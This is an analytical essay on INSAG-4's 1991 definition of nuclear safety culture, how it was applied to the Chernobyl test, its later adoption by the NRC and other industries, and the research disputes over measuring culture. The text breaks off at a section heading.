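# INSAG-4 and the idea of safety culture after Chernobyl

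## INSAG-4's definition and tests of safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), the panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the words "safety culture" without defining them in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident, the explosion of a reactor at a nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine that April. In March 1988, INSAG-3, the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants*, set out general principles for designing and running reactors. In it, INSAG called safety culture "crucial" and made it a fundamental principle of management. INSAG explained the concept mostly in terms of people: personal dedication and accountability in everyone whose work bears on plant safety, and "an all pervading safety thinking" that guards against complacency. This explanation gave plant managers no way to find out whether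 their plant had a safety culture.

The IAEA asked member states for comments on INSAG-3 only after publishing it. It received more than 56 sets from 25 countries, according to *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, a 1989 article in the agency's bulletin. Most were favourable. Some correspondents worried that people would interpret the principles subjectively, and many wrote about safety culture in particular. INSAG already had safety culture on its work programme and now extended the topic beyond the operation of plants.

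The IAEA published INSAG-4, *Safety Culture*, in February 1991. The report is about thirty pages long, presents the common view of INSAG's fourteen members, and was not binding. The IAEA's governing board must approve its safety standards, but the Director General alone can authorize expert reports like this one.

### The definition

INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

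This definition first appeared in INSAG-4, five years after the accident, though it is often credited to INSAG-1, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG-1 introduced the term, stating that plants must supplement their formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture". It described this as a process of reinforcement to use alongside discipline, but went little further. In his foreword to INSAG-4, the Director General conceded that the meaning had stayed open to interpretation after both earlier reports. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) also gives INSAG-4 as the source of the definition.

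INSAG said that it had composed the sentence carefully, and the phrases do repay a slow reading.

In the phrase "characteristics and attitudes", characteristics are features of an organization that an outsider can look up, such as reporting lines, budgets and review committees, while attitudes are habits of thought. The next words, "in organizations and individuals", put somewhat more emphasis on organizations than INSAG-3, which had put personal dedication first. Under the 1991 definition, a company or ministry could have a poor safety culture even if all its employees were conscientious.

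INSAG used the verb "establishes" in the original definition, and so defined safety culture by its effect. Any mix of characteristics and attitudes that gets safety issues the attention they deserve counts as a safety culture, but the definition doesn't specify which mix does so. INSAG spends most of the report trying to identify it.

INSAG was not entirely consistent about giving safety "overriding priority". It wanted the operator's policy statement to give safety the utmost priority, ahead of production or schedules if necessary, but elsewhere it said, much more weakly, that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives". In a 1995 conference paper, *Some Cultural Flavors of Safety Culture*, the Finnish researcher Björn Wahlström objected that the concept overemphasized nuclear safety and neglected the balance with economics, though a plant that earns money can better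 afford improvements.

The definition covers only "nuclear plant safety issues", so it excludes a fall from a ladder. (The IAEA extended the concept to conventional and personal safety in 1998.) INSAG asked for attention in proportion to an issue's significance, not maximum vigilance about everything, which no staff could keep up. But staff can give proportionate attention only if somebody has already judged the significance correctly. INSAG recognized that people who do not understand a risk may give it too little attention, so it wanted training to cover the reasons behind procedures.

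### Three propositions

INSAG built the report on three propositions. The first is the definition itself, including the claim that safety culture is a matter of both attitude and structure.

INSAG acknowledged that dedication and a questioning mind are intangible, but said they "lead naturally to tangible manifestations" that an assessor can use to test for the underlying attitudes. Assessment depends on this link, which INSAG offered as a starting perception, without data. If the link does not hold, the indicators at the back of the report do not measure those attitudes.

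The last proposition is that good practice is not enough if people carry it out mechanically. Duties important to safety require alertness, thought, full knowledge, sound judgement and a sense of accountability. This is sensible, but it complicates the claim about evidence. If a crew can follow every procedure without thinking, an assessor who watches it do so learns little about its attitudes. INSAG did not discuss this tension, though the form of its indicators looks like a response to it.

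### Policy, managers and individuals

INSAG set out requirements at three levels and put the highest of them outside the plant altogether, with the legislature. Governments give regulators enough staff, money and power, and then leave them free of undue interference. Regulators need a safety culture of their own. They write requirements that are clear without being too prescriptive, and they recognize that the main responsibility for safety stays with the operator. (INSAG wrote all of this in the present tense, as if everyone already did it, and explained that these were the conditions it wanted to promote.)

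The operating company also belongs to the policy level. It issues a safety policy statement to all staff and, if it is large, maintains an internal safety unit that reports to senior management. It employs enough experienced people that nobody rushes safety work. It also arranges regular reviews of its practices by competent people from outside the normal chain of command, in a way that does not look like "a punitive search for shortcomings". Nuclear safety is an important item on its board's agenda.

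Managers turn policy into working conditions. They define each person's responsibilities without gaps or overlaps, keep procedures clear and up to date, check that staff are competent, and bring in outsiders to audit the work. INSAG considered these practices, which shape the working environment, the key to individual attitudes.

INSAG-4 describes an individual's part in safety culture as a combination of a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. The questioning attitude is set out as eleven questions to consider before starting a safety-related task, including whether there are any unusual circumstances and what could go wrong. In routine work, a trained person will go through them almost automatically. The rigorous and prudent approach includes understanding and following procedures, avoiding shortcuts, and stopping to think when a problem arises. Communication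 means getting information from others and passing it on, recording both routine and unusual results, and suggesting improvements.

INSAG-4 is not entirely clear about how much responsibility falls on the individual. It opens by stating that, acts of God aside, any problem at a nuclear plant originates in some way in human error, and it calls the part on individuals "especially important". But it also says that safety culture "flows down" from senior management.

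### Bonuses, errors and sanctions

Paragraphs 47 to 50 of INSAG-4, among the most concrete in the report, cover rewards and punishments. Under these paragraphs, managers praise particularly commendable attitudes to safety and try to reward them tangibly. INSAG did not forbid production bonuses, but it required that reward systems not encourage high output at the expense of safety, so incentives depend on safety performance as well as production.

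INSAG-4 describes errors as "less … a matter of concern than … a source of experience". Staff find, report and correct imperfections in their own work so that others can avoid them, and they get help to improve when they need it. But managers accept that they have to take disciplinary measures for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, because otherwise safety may suffer. INSAG called this a delicate balance and added the condition that managers do not apply sanctions in a way that encourages people to conceal errors.

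The condition is a good one, but it concerns consequences. INSAG gave no method for telling gross negligence from an honest mistake with a bad outcome, and a worker deciding whether to report something needs to know in advance which of the two the manager will judge it to be.

### The appendix of indicators

INSAG expected everyone in the industry to read the requirements and reply, "But this is what we do already". It added an appendix of questions to get past that reply.

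INSAG-4 lists its questions in 143 numbered items: 22 for government and regulators, 105 for operating organizations, 8 for research organizations and 8 for design organizations. Of the 105 items for operating organizations, 19 are about the attitudes of managers and 20 are about the attitudes of individuals. Many items contain several questions, and a single item on managers and training contains five.

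The questions in INSAG-4's appendix vary widely. Some call for a figure, such as the fraction of the senior shift person's time that goes on administration. Others call for an example, such as a case in which attitude to safety helped decide a promotion. Others are hypothetical, and the best of these have no obvious right answer. One is what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. Carrying on would be mechanical and improvising would break the rule about procedures, so the operator has to explain the answer, which makes it informative. A few less searching questions concern a country's support for the IAEA's own review missions. The IAEA's *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994), which turned the appendix into a manual for visiting assessors, reworded the handful of questions that looked like promotion of IAEA services.

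INSAG rejected using the list as a yes/no checklist because no list could be comprehensive or fit every circumstance. The questions were meant to provoke thought and make organizations examine themselves, and readers could add their own. Ticking off all 143 questions would also be the kind of mechanical practice that INSAG warned against.

Still, a fair number of the items can be answered with a plain yes or no, such as "Has a safety policy statement been issued?" Whether the list works as INSAG intended therefore depends on the person asking. The 1994 guidelines keep the questions open, add follow-up prompts and descriptions of good answers, and avoid scores and ratings because their purpose is to find areas for improvement rather than rank plants. Wahlström still warned that using such guidelines literally, without understanding, may direct attention in the wrong directions, and that performance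 indicators can become ends in themselves.

### The questions applied to the Chernobyl test

The illustration below, which is not INSAG's own, applies some of the tests in INSAG-4 with hindsight to the experiment that ended in the destruction of Chernobyl's Unit 4 on 26 April 1986. Staff wanted to see whether a turbine generator that was running down could briefly power essential equipment. The facts come from INSAG-1, INSAG's first account of the accident, and from INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which revised it.

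Paragraph 75 of INSAG-4 calls for a "systematic independent examination" of special activities such as tests. INSAG-1 records that electrical specialists drew up the Chernobyl test programme and that station staff let it go ahead without the required formal approval from the station's own safety group. An independent examination would have exposed this omission and found that the programme took the emergency core cooling system out of service. INSAG later concluded that disabling the system did not affect the accident, but it considered running the reactor at half power for about eleven hours with the system blocked a sign of poor safety culture.

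However, the paragraph covers tests "with safety implications", so it applies only when somebody has already seen a danger, and the people at Chernobyl presumed that their tests had no such implications. An examiner would also have been reading a plan for a test at 700 megawatts of thermal power or more, while the crew ran it at 200. Nothing in the programme would have revealed the positive scram, the design fault by which fully withdrawn shutdown rods could at first add power when they went in. The examiner would have needed to know the reactor to foresee it. INSAG-7 concludes that independent review of the design would "surely" have brought the deficiencies to light, but that is a much larger task than vetting one night's experiment.

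INSAG wanted assessors to find out whether staff stop and think in an unforeseen situation. When the Chernobyl crew could not get the power back up to 700 megawatts, they changed the test conditions on the spot, and in 1992 INSAG wrote that they "did not stop and think". This close match is weaker evidence that the question is useful than it looks, because INSAG had studied the accident before writing the question and then used the question's words to judge the crew.

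Thinking would probably not have told the operators enough. They needed to know the operating reactivity margin, a measure of how much control-rod absorption remains in the core. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and INSAG thought it likely that the operator did not know the value during the critical part of the test. The operators had learned to treat the margin's lower limit as a way to keep power even across the core, and did not know that a low margin made the reactor itself more dangerous. By then, shutting down was also hazardous because it meant inserting the rods. The crew had blocked an automatic shutdown that would have come at the start of the test. INSAG-1 stated that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 INSAG thought it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

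The answer can also depend on when an assessor asks. In March 1986, the same operators would very likely have answered the question with a confident yes. The plant's record would not have raised much doubt either. INSAG-4 treats availability and unplanned shutdowns as a measure of attention to safety, and INSAG wrote in 1986 that Unit 4 had been "the most successful" unit of its type.

The questions for research organizations are more relevant to the fault in the control rods. One item is whether there is a mechanism for reporting information that may invalidate earlier safety analyses, what the appeal route is if the first notification is ineffective, and how often people use it. The history of the positive scram effect closely matches this situation. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania identified the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants with RBMK reactors,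 the Soviet graphite-moderated, water-cooled type used at Chernobyl. He promised design changes but made none, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he had recommended. An assessor would correctly have been told that a reporting mechanism existed, but asking about the appeal route would have exposed the failure.

The eight items for design organizations might have exposed a different problem. Five of them are about computer codes, including whether designers have validated the codes for the specific circumstances. The RBMK's design documents gave a negative void coefficient for steady operation, meaning that extra steam in the core would slow the chain reaction. Calculations after the accident gave a positive one, meaning that extra steam would speed it up. Designers might have found that discrepancy years earlier if they had taken the validation question seriously. But none of the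 eight items covers whether the designer has corrected a fault already known to everyone concerned. A design organization with validated codes, outside experts and a full set of audits could have answered all eight well and still left the control rods unchanged.

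## How regulators and other industries adopted the idea

INSAG-4 was only advice, so its influence depended on other bodies turning it into requirements. The IAEA moved slowly. *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, published in 2002 as INSAG-15, still held that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated". It kept the 1991 definition word for word and addressed mainly executives and supervisors.

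### The IAEA after 1991

INSAG-15 included one substantial addition that the IAEA had made in 1998, a description of three stages in the development of safety culture. At first, an organization equates safety with obeying outside rules, and staff regard it as management's job. Later, the organization sets its own safety goals and plans work around them, though safety professionals still largely impose the system on everyone else. In the final stage, most employees are actively involved in improving safety and openly challenge poor practice. INSAG thought that most nuclear organizations had reached the second stage and that fewer had reached the third.

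The 1998 scale changed the concept of safety culture even though the definition stayed the same. A plant that gave safety issues due attention purely through strict rules would have had a safety culture under INSAG-4's wording, but would be only at the first stage of the new scale. INSAG admitted that the stages were idealized and that parts of one organization could be at different stages. It also warned managers against neglecting rules and engineering in pursuit of the last stage.

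INSAG-15 explains well how workers stop following rules. Those who see no point in a minor requirement start working around it, and the habit can spread until they no longer treat even vital procedures as binding. INSAG recommended fewer and clearer procedures, with the reasons explained.

The IAEA also widened its definition of safety culture. Its 2007 glossary, as Rzentkowski (2016) quotes it, replaced "nuclear plant safety issues" with "protection and safety issues", which extended the definition to hospitals and other users of radiation.

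The IAEA took the larger step in 2016, when it published GSR Part 2, *Leadership and Management for Safety*. It is one of the agency's safety requirements, which use the word "shall", and it includes a requirement on culture for safety and others on measurement and assessment. But IAEA requirements bind only the agency's own operations and those it assists, and they have legal force elsewhere only if a country writes them into its regulations.

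By then the IAEA described safety culture with five attributes, while the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) and its American counterpart, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had their own principles. An IAEA adviser told World Nuclear News, in *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, that organizations were struggling with guidelines "similar in intent but different in structure". The agency and its partners merged them into the IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document with ten traits and 43 attributes. They also wanted a model that translated well and relied less on Western ideas of culture.

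INSAG-4's appendix gave about equal space to the attitudes of managers and of individuals. The IAEA's 2020 model instead has eight attributes under leader responsibility and three under individual responsibility, although individuals are also prominent under other traits, such as questioning attitude. Like INSAG, the IAEA insisted that its list was not a checklist.

The IAEA has since moved towards making this kind of list part of its formal guidance. A draft of its *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), a guide to meeting GSR Part 2 that replaces one from 2006, has an appendix of traits and attributes. A bookseller lists *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026) with a publication date of May 2026. During drafting, one commenter proposed "safety culture" for the title, but the IAEA (2025) refused, saying that "culture for safety" was the newer term and matched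 GSR Part 2. The newer term also avoids suggesting that a company can install a safety culture separate from its ordinary culture.

### The American policy statement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up safety culture in response to incidents at American plants as well as Chernobyl. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page, an incident at the Peach Bottom plant led to a 1989 policy on the conduct of operations. After managers at Millstone retaliated against whistleblowers, the NRC issued another policy in 1996 on workers' freedom to raise concerns.

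In 2002, leaking boric acid was found to have eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head at Davis-Besse in Ohio, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The discovery led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its Reactor Oversight Process, the system by which it inspects and grades operating reactors, between 2002 and 2006 so that inspectors could better detect weaknesses in safety culture.

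Security problems at nuclear plants next led the NRC to broaden its safety culture policy. The agency ordered tighter security after the attacks of September 2001, and in the most visible failure that followed, officers at one plant slept in a "ready room" during their shift. In 2008 the commissioners told staff to extend the policy to security and to everyone the agency licensed, which led to the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011).

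NRC staff began with INSAG's definition and modified it, but the final wording came from a February 2010 workshop of industry, medical and public representatives. This wording defines nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result from a collective commitment by leaders and individuals "to emphasize safety over competing goals", in order to protect people and the environment. The NRC thus defines safety culture by a commitment and the values and behaviors that result from it, whereas INSAG-4 defined it by its effect. The NRC's definition also includes the conflict between safety and other goals, which the statement elsewhere lists as production, schedule and cost.

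The policy lists nine traits:

- leadership safety values and actions
- problem identification and resolution
- personal accountability
- work processes
- continuous learning
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communication
- a respectful work environment
- a questioning attitude

The workshop did not include the last of these traits, although INSAG-4 had put it first among an individual's duties. NRC staff wanted a trait that addressed complacency, and they added this one after an INPO study found strong support for it among plant personnel.

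International organizations then adopted the American wording. INPO aligned its terms with the NRC's in *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*. By 2013 WANO was using the American definition, and the IAEA's ten harmonized traits are essentially the NRC's nine plus decision-making.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) policy statement covers far more organizations than INSAG-4 did, including hospitals, industrial radiographers and component suppliers, but it is not binding on any of them. A US agency can penalize a company for breaking a rule made through a formal legal process, whereas a policy statement guides the agency's staff and sets out what the agency expects of others. The NRC said it could not enforce the statement against licensees or require the states that oversee many users of radioactive materials to adopt it. It kept open the option of a rule but thought a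 statement would engage people better. It also promised to leave the monitoring of values to the organizations, and noted that it had not developed the traits listed in the statement for use in inspections.

Dave Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014), scathingly criticised the NRC for declaring positive safety cultures "swell" without requiring them. He was right that the law did not require them, but the NRC did have some practical influence over safety culture at power reactors through its inspection programme, rather than its policy.

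### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees safety culture largely through the labels its inspectors give to deficiencies. They grade each deficiency's significance by colour: green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. They can also label it with an underlying cause, such as complacency or poor resources. The NRC calls these cause labels cross-cutting aspects because the same cause can affect many kinds of work. One finding is weak evidence about a plant's culture, but several with the same cause label may reveal a pattern.

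In June 2025 NRC staff proposed cutting the labels from 23 to 3. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) argued that this would reduce subjectivity and save the time inspectors and plant staff spent settling on a cause. The commissioners agreed in January 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Inspectors will keep only the broad areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and the environment for raising concerns. A plant with complacent crews, for example, could now receive the same label as one with too few tools.

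How much is lost by this depends on how good the old labels were. The commissioners disagreed about what to do next. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five disapproved of some part of the package. One commissioner called the labelling programme too subjective in a published vote sheet, but pointed out that it was the only part of reactor oversight that captured insights into safety culture. The commissioner wanted staff to look for objective ways of evaluating it.

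Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, opposed that search. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) cites reviews in 2014 and 2020 which found that the programme duplicated itself and spent much effort on minor issues. He thought the NRC already knew enough about safety culture from the policy statement, resident inspectors, supplemental inspections and industry bodies, and that it had few specialists in behavioural science. The final decision calls for staff to find a more objective way to assign a recurring theme, but not an objective way to evaluate safety culture.

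Nieh's case against the labels is stronger than his case that the remaining sources are enough. The NRC can learn about conditions at a plant from inspectors but not from a policy statement, and it has reduced inspections too. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners adopted a leaner programme that, together with other changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency justified the changes by citing the fleet's improved performance since 2000.

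One of the affected inspections examines how well plants find and fix their own problems. Nieh had cited it as a further layer of defence against declining performance. In 2023 the commissioners refused to reduce its frequency from every two years to every three. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, describes the 2026 changes, under which the inspection takes place every three years, uses two inspectors instead of four, and covers one area instead of four.

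Under another change, a white finding that the plant identifies itself no longer counts towards closer NRC scrutiny, although inspectors still check the repair. This gives managers a reason to report trouble, as INSAG wanted. The commissioners also decided that several white findings will no longer add up to a "degraded performance" rating. Staff noted that no plant had reached that rating through accumulated white findings since 2015, so the immediate effect may be small. But one would expect a weakening safety culture to show up as an accumulation of moderate problems.

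These decisions followed political pressure in which "culture" had taken on a different meaning. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) blamed an "overly risk-averse culture" at the NRC for its failure to license new reactors. The accompanying executive order added facilitating nuclear power to the agency's mission and told it to consider economic and national security benefits as well as safety. The NRC began what it called "strategic culture reform". In December 2025 its website still carried the policy statement, which expects plant owners to emphasize safety over competing goals, even though the NRC itself was under orders to weigh more of those goals.

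### Aviation

On 11 September 1991, seven months after the IAEA published INSAG-4, Continental Express flight 2574 broke up over Texas, killing all 14 people on board. Mechanics had removed 47 screws from the leading edge of the tailplane the night before, and the next shift did not put them back. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash chiefly to maintenance and inspection staff who had not followed procedures.

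John Lauber, a member of the board, dissented. He wanted the probable cause to begin with management's failure to establish a corporate culture that encouraged and enforced those procedures. He used the term "corporate culture" rather than "safety culture", but his argument was close to INSAG's: if work goes unrecorded across a whole shift system, the explanation probably lies with management rather than the mechanics.

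International rules were more procedural. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, gathered its safety management requirements into Annex 19. Airlines and other operators must have a safety management system, a set of formal procedures for identifying hazards, controlling risks and checking their own performance. Regulators can audit such a system far more easily than they can audit attitudes. The United States introduced this requirement for airlines in 2015 and extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2024.

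Boeing's experience shows why safety management procedures may not be enough. The company already had a voluntary safety management system in February 2024, when an expert panel that Congress had set up after two 737 MAX crashes reported a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture. The panel also doubted that Boeing's reporting channels protected staff from retaliation. The month before, a door plug had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. In 2025 the NTSB attributed that accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. Fasteners were also missing on flight 2574, but in that case the board did not name the company first.

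### Healthcare

The US Institute of Medicine brought the idea to a wide medical audience in 1999 with *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals, and urged hospitals to build a culture of safety in which staff could report errors and learn from them.

Hospitals then needed a way to tell whether they had a safety culture. In 2004 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality released its Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a staff questionnaire on matters such as teamwork, staffing and the response to error. The survey took its definition from Britain's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations rather than from INSAG-4. In 1993 the committee had described safety culture as the product of the values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies and patterns of behaviour that determine an organization's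 commitment to health and safety management, and its style and proficiency in it.

The British definition of safety culture suits surveys much better than INSAG-4's. Under INSAG-4, a culture that neglects safety is not a safety culture, whereas under the British definition every organization has one, good or bad, and researchers can use a questionnaire to try to find out which. Surveys also shifted the evidence from records and interviews towards what employees say in questionnaires, which researchers often call safety climate.

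### Rail and spaceflight

Accident investigators in other industries used the idea to connect a technical failure with the organization responsible for it. In 2009, two Metrorail trains collided near Fort Totten station in Washington, killing nine people, after a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The NTSB listed the transit authority's lack of a safety culture as a contributing cause. The NRC later used the case as teaching material for the nuclear industry in its *Safety Culture Educational Resource*.

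The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that came off the fuel tank and damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles before without disaster, and managers had come to accept it as normal, so INSAG-4's questions about unusual circumstances would not have helped much.

### AI developers

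The term has also reached companies that develop artificial intelligence, where it is so far less established than in nuclear power or aviation. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-head of the OpenAI team working on control of highly capable AI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes" had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the same conflict between safety and production that INSAG had described, but this was one departing manager's judgement, not the finding of an inquiry. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture". The suggested signs of one include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys on whether employees feel able to raise concerns. Much of this resembles INSAG-4, published in 1991. The code is voluntary,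 but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI law, which gives its provisions on culture somewhat more weight than the NRC's policy statement has.

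## Measurement, vagueness and blame

Researchers have argued seriously about safety culture since the late 1990s and early 2000s, when journals such as *Work & Stress* and *Safety Science* published special issues on it. In 2026 the NRC's commissioners disagreed about whether their staff should look for an objective way to evaluate safety culture.

### What kind of thing a culture is

By 2000 the Dutch researcher Frank Guldenmund had listed nearly 20 definitions of safety culture and safety climate. Their differences in wording matter less than a disagreement about what managers can do. The functionalist view is that safety culture is something an organization has, like a training programme, and that managers can measure and improve it. The interpretive view, which comes from anthropology and sociology, is that culture is the shared meaning people build up by working together. On this view,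 researchers can learn about it by watching and listening for a long time, but nobody can install it. Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, quotes an early warning by Barry Turner and two colleagues that culture is not a set of practices to implement "on a Monday morning after a week end course".

INSAG-4 is functionalist, in that INSAG set out what governments and managers should do and expected the right attitudes to follow. An anthropologist would doubt both that attitudes follow so reliably and that a plant has only one culture. Operators, engineers and executives do different work and see different information, so they may judge the same leak differently. These differences are dangerous if the groups don't talk to each other, but they help when one group notices something another has missed.

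Guldenmund later proposed that the approaches complement each other, with fieldwork explaining how a culture came about, questionnaires describing its present state, and managers' programmes aimed at its future. The division is sensible, though Le Coze complains that the proposal was neither taken further nor tested.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins went further and proposed in 2016 that the term be abandoned. Hopkins accepts the idea of culture, which he defines as "the way we do things around here", but objects to attaching "safety" to it. An organization's habits affect safety along with cost and quality, so searching for a separate safety culture can distract investigators from the ordinary culture behind both good and bad decisions. Hopkins would rather ask how organizational culture influences safety. This would clear up some confusion, but "organizational culture" is no easier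 to define or measure. The IAEA's switch to "culture for safety" is slightly closer to Hopkins's position, though it keeps both words.

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who helped the oil industry develop safety programmes, had already answered this kind of criticism in 2007. Hudson favours a ladder of maturity that lets a company see where it stands and what the next step up would involve. Hudson wrote that the fine distinctions of academic theory are "too fragile to base a system on if that system is to work". This is a fair point, since refinery managers have to act before anthropologists agree. But it makes success in practice the test, and there is little published evidence of success. Consultants run many of the improvement programmes and have little reason to publish results, and a fall in the risk of a major accident is very hard to detect.

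From 2001 Norway's petroleum regulations required companies to promote a "sound health, environment and safety culture" without defining the term. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, analysed the regulator's documents and interviewed six of its officials. Some officials said they had left the term imprecise on purpose, to make companies think. The officials had wanted attention to management and working conditions, and were surprised and disappointed when companies responded with compliance programmes aimed at the attitudes and behaviour of individual workers.

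The regulator rewrote the provision in 2011 and stated in the accompanying guidance that culture is "not an individual quality". Officials also came to prefer "barrier management", which sets concrete requirements for the equipment and procedures that stop an accident. Some researchers had defended the ambiguity, arguing that it could lead companies to explore problems they would otherwise ignore. Perhaps it did in places, but a company that can choose what a term means may well choose the meaning that costs the least to satisfy.

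### The charge of circularity

INSAG-4 defines safety culture as whatever gets safety issues the attention they warrant. Under this definition, blaming an accident on poor safety culture adds nothing to the finding that some issue did not get that attention, which is an easy conclusion to reach after an accident.

Bye and colleagues make this charge against the Norwegian regulator's accident reports. In a report on a fatal lifting accident in December 2000, investigators described many breaches of the rules and stated that a culture of accepting breaches had developed. A reader could easily take that culture to be the cause of the breaches, which would reduce the argument to "violations are caused by violations". An investigator who has found a poor culture may also stop looking, when it would be more useful to ask why people broke the rules and whether anyone could have done the job while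 following them.

In *Taming Prometheus*, a sociologist's review of the field, Silbey (2009) also objects that safety culture is "observable only when it ceases to exist", because people usually recognize safety by the absence of accidents.

Taken literally, INSAG-4's definition concerns attention rather than outcomes, so it isn't circular. A plant could give an issue the attention it deserved and still have an accident through bad luck, and a neglectful plant could run for decades without one. The difficulty lies in the words "warranted by their significance". The anthropologist Constance Perin, whom Silbey quotes, called determining that significance "the crux of the quandary". Before an accident, people can reasonably disagree about how significant an issue is, but afterwards its significance looks obvious.

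INSAG's own use of the term is a reason for caution, because safety culture as an explanation can't depend very closely on the facts of the accident. INSAG drew the lesson of safety culture from Chernobyl in 1986, when it mainly blamed the operators, and drew it again in 1992, after it had shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It did change whose culture it faulted, and in 1992 it included the designers and regulators, but it kept the same explanation after a large change in the facts.

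The best reply to the charge is to assess safety culture at each plant first and then see which plants have more trouble. If assessors can identify those plants in advance, the concept has some content of its own.

### Safety climate and what it predicts

Most researchers who have tried to measure safety culture have used questionnaires on safety climate. The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar was measuring climate in factories in 1980, six years before INSAG wrote about safety culture. Culture is supposed to be the deeper pattern of assumptions that produces the answers. But questionnaires are cheap and give numbers, so climate has become the usual substitute for culture, and many researchers report climate scores as culture.

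Evidence of this kind was slow to emerge in nuclear power. An early survey of the field for the NRC found that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to come by for chemical plants. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), the most comprehensive American study, came later, from two NRC researchers and one from INPO. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to complete a survey and got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. They averaged the answers to 60 questions at each site and compared the averages with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and 2011.

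The table gives the correlations that Morrow and colleagues found for the overall score. A negative figure means that plants with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure of trouble at the plant | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cause label | −0.39* | −0.20 |
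| Those labelled human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those labelled problem identification and resolution | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes that concerned the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

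The significant correlations correspond to between 7 and 21 per cent of the variation in performance, and all but one have the expected sign. The results partly answer the charge of circularity, because workers filled in the survey before the events of 2011.

However, inspectors assign the cause labels partly to capture weaknesses in culture, so a correlation between the survey and the labels compares one judgement of culture with another. Shutdowns and lost output are better tests. The pattern also changes from one year to the next, and only three of the eleven measures have a significant correlation in both years. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so it matters little whether a figure falls just above or just below that threshold.

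Morrow and colleagues' published statistics also imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual answers was between plants, with the rest among people at the same plant. An average over 46 colleagues can still be fairly stable, but so much variation within plants is not what one would expect if everyone at a plant shared a single culture.

Cause and effect are even harder to determine. Workers at a plant that has just had three emergency shutdowns have good reason to rate its safety lower, and plants with problems tend to keep having them, so a correlation between workers' ratings and the plant's record the next year doesn't show which came first. Morrow and colleagues acknowledged that a single survey could not establish causation.

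A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues statistically pooled earlier studies from many industries and separated the effect of climate on later injuries from the effect of injuries on later climate. It found that injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. Morrow and colleagues cite the Beus analysis's average correlation between organizational climate and injury rates as −0.24, over 11 studies. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis suggests the opposite direction, with a stronger average link in prospective studies (0.35) than in retrospective ones (0.22), though only six studies were prospective, compared with 25 retrospective. Climate and injuries probably affect each other. In a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, climate predicted workers' motivation and, through it, their behaviour. Behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate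 did not predict them directly.

### A good score before a blowout

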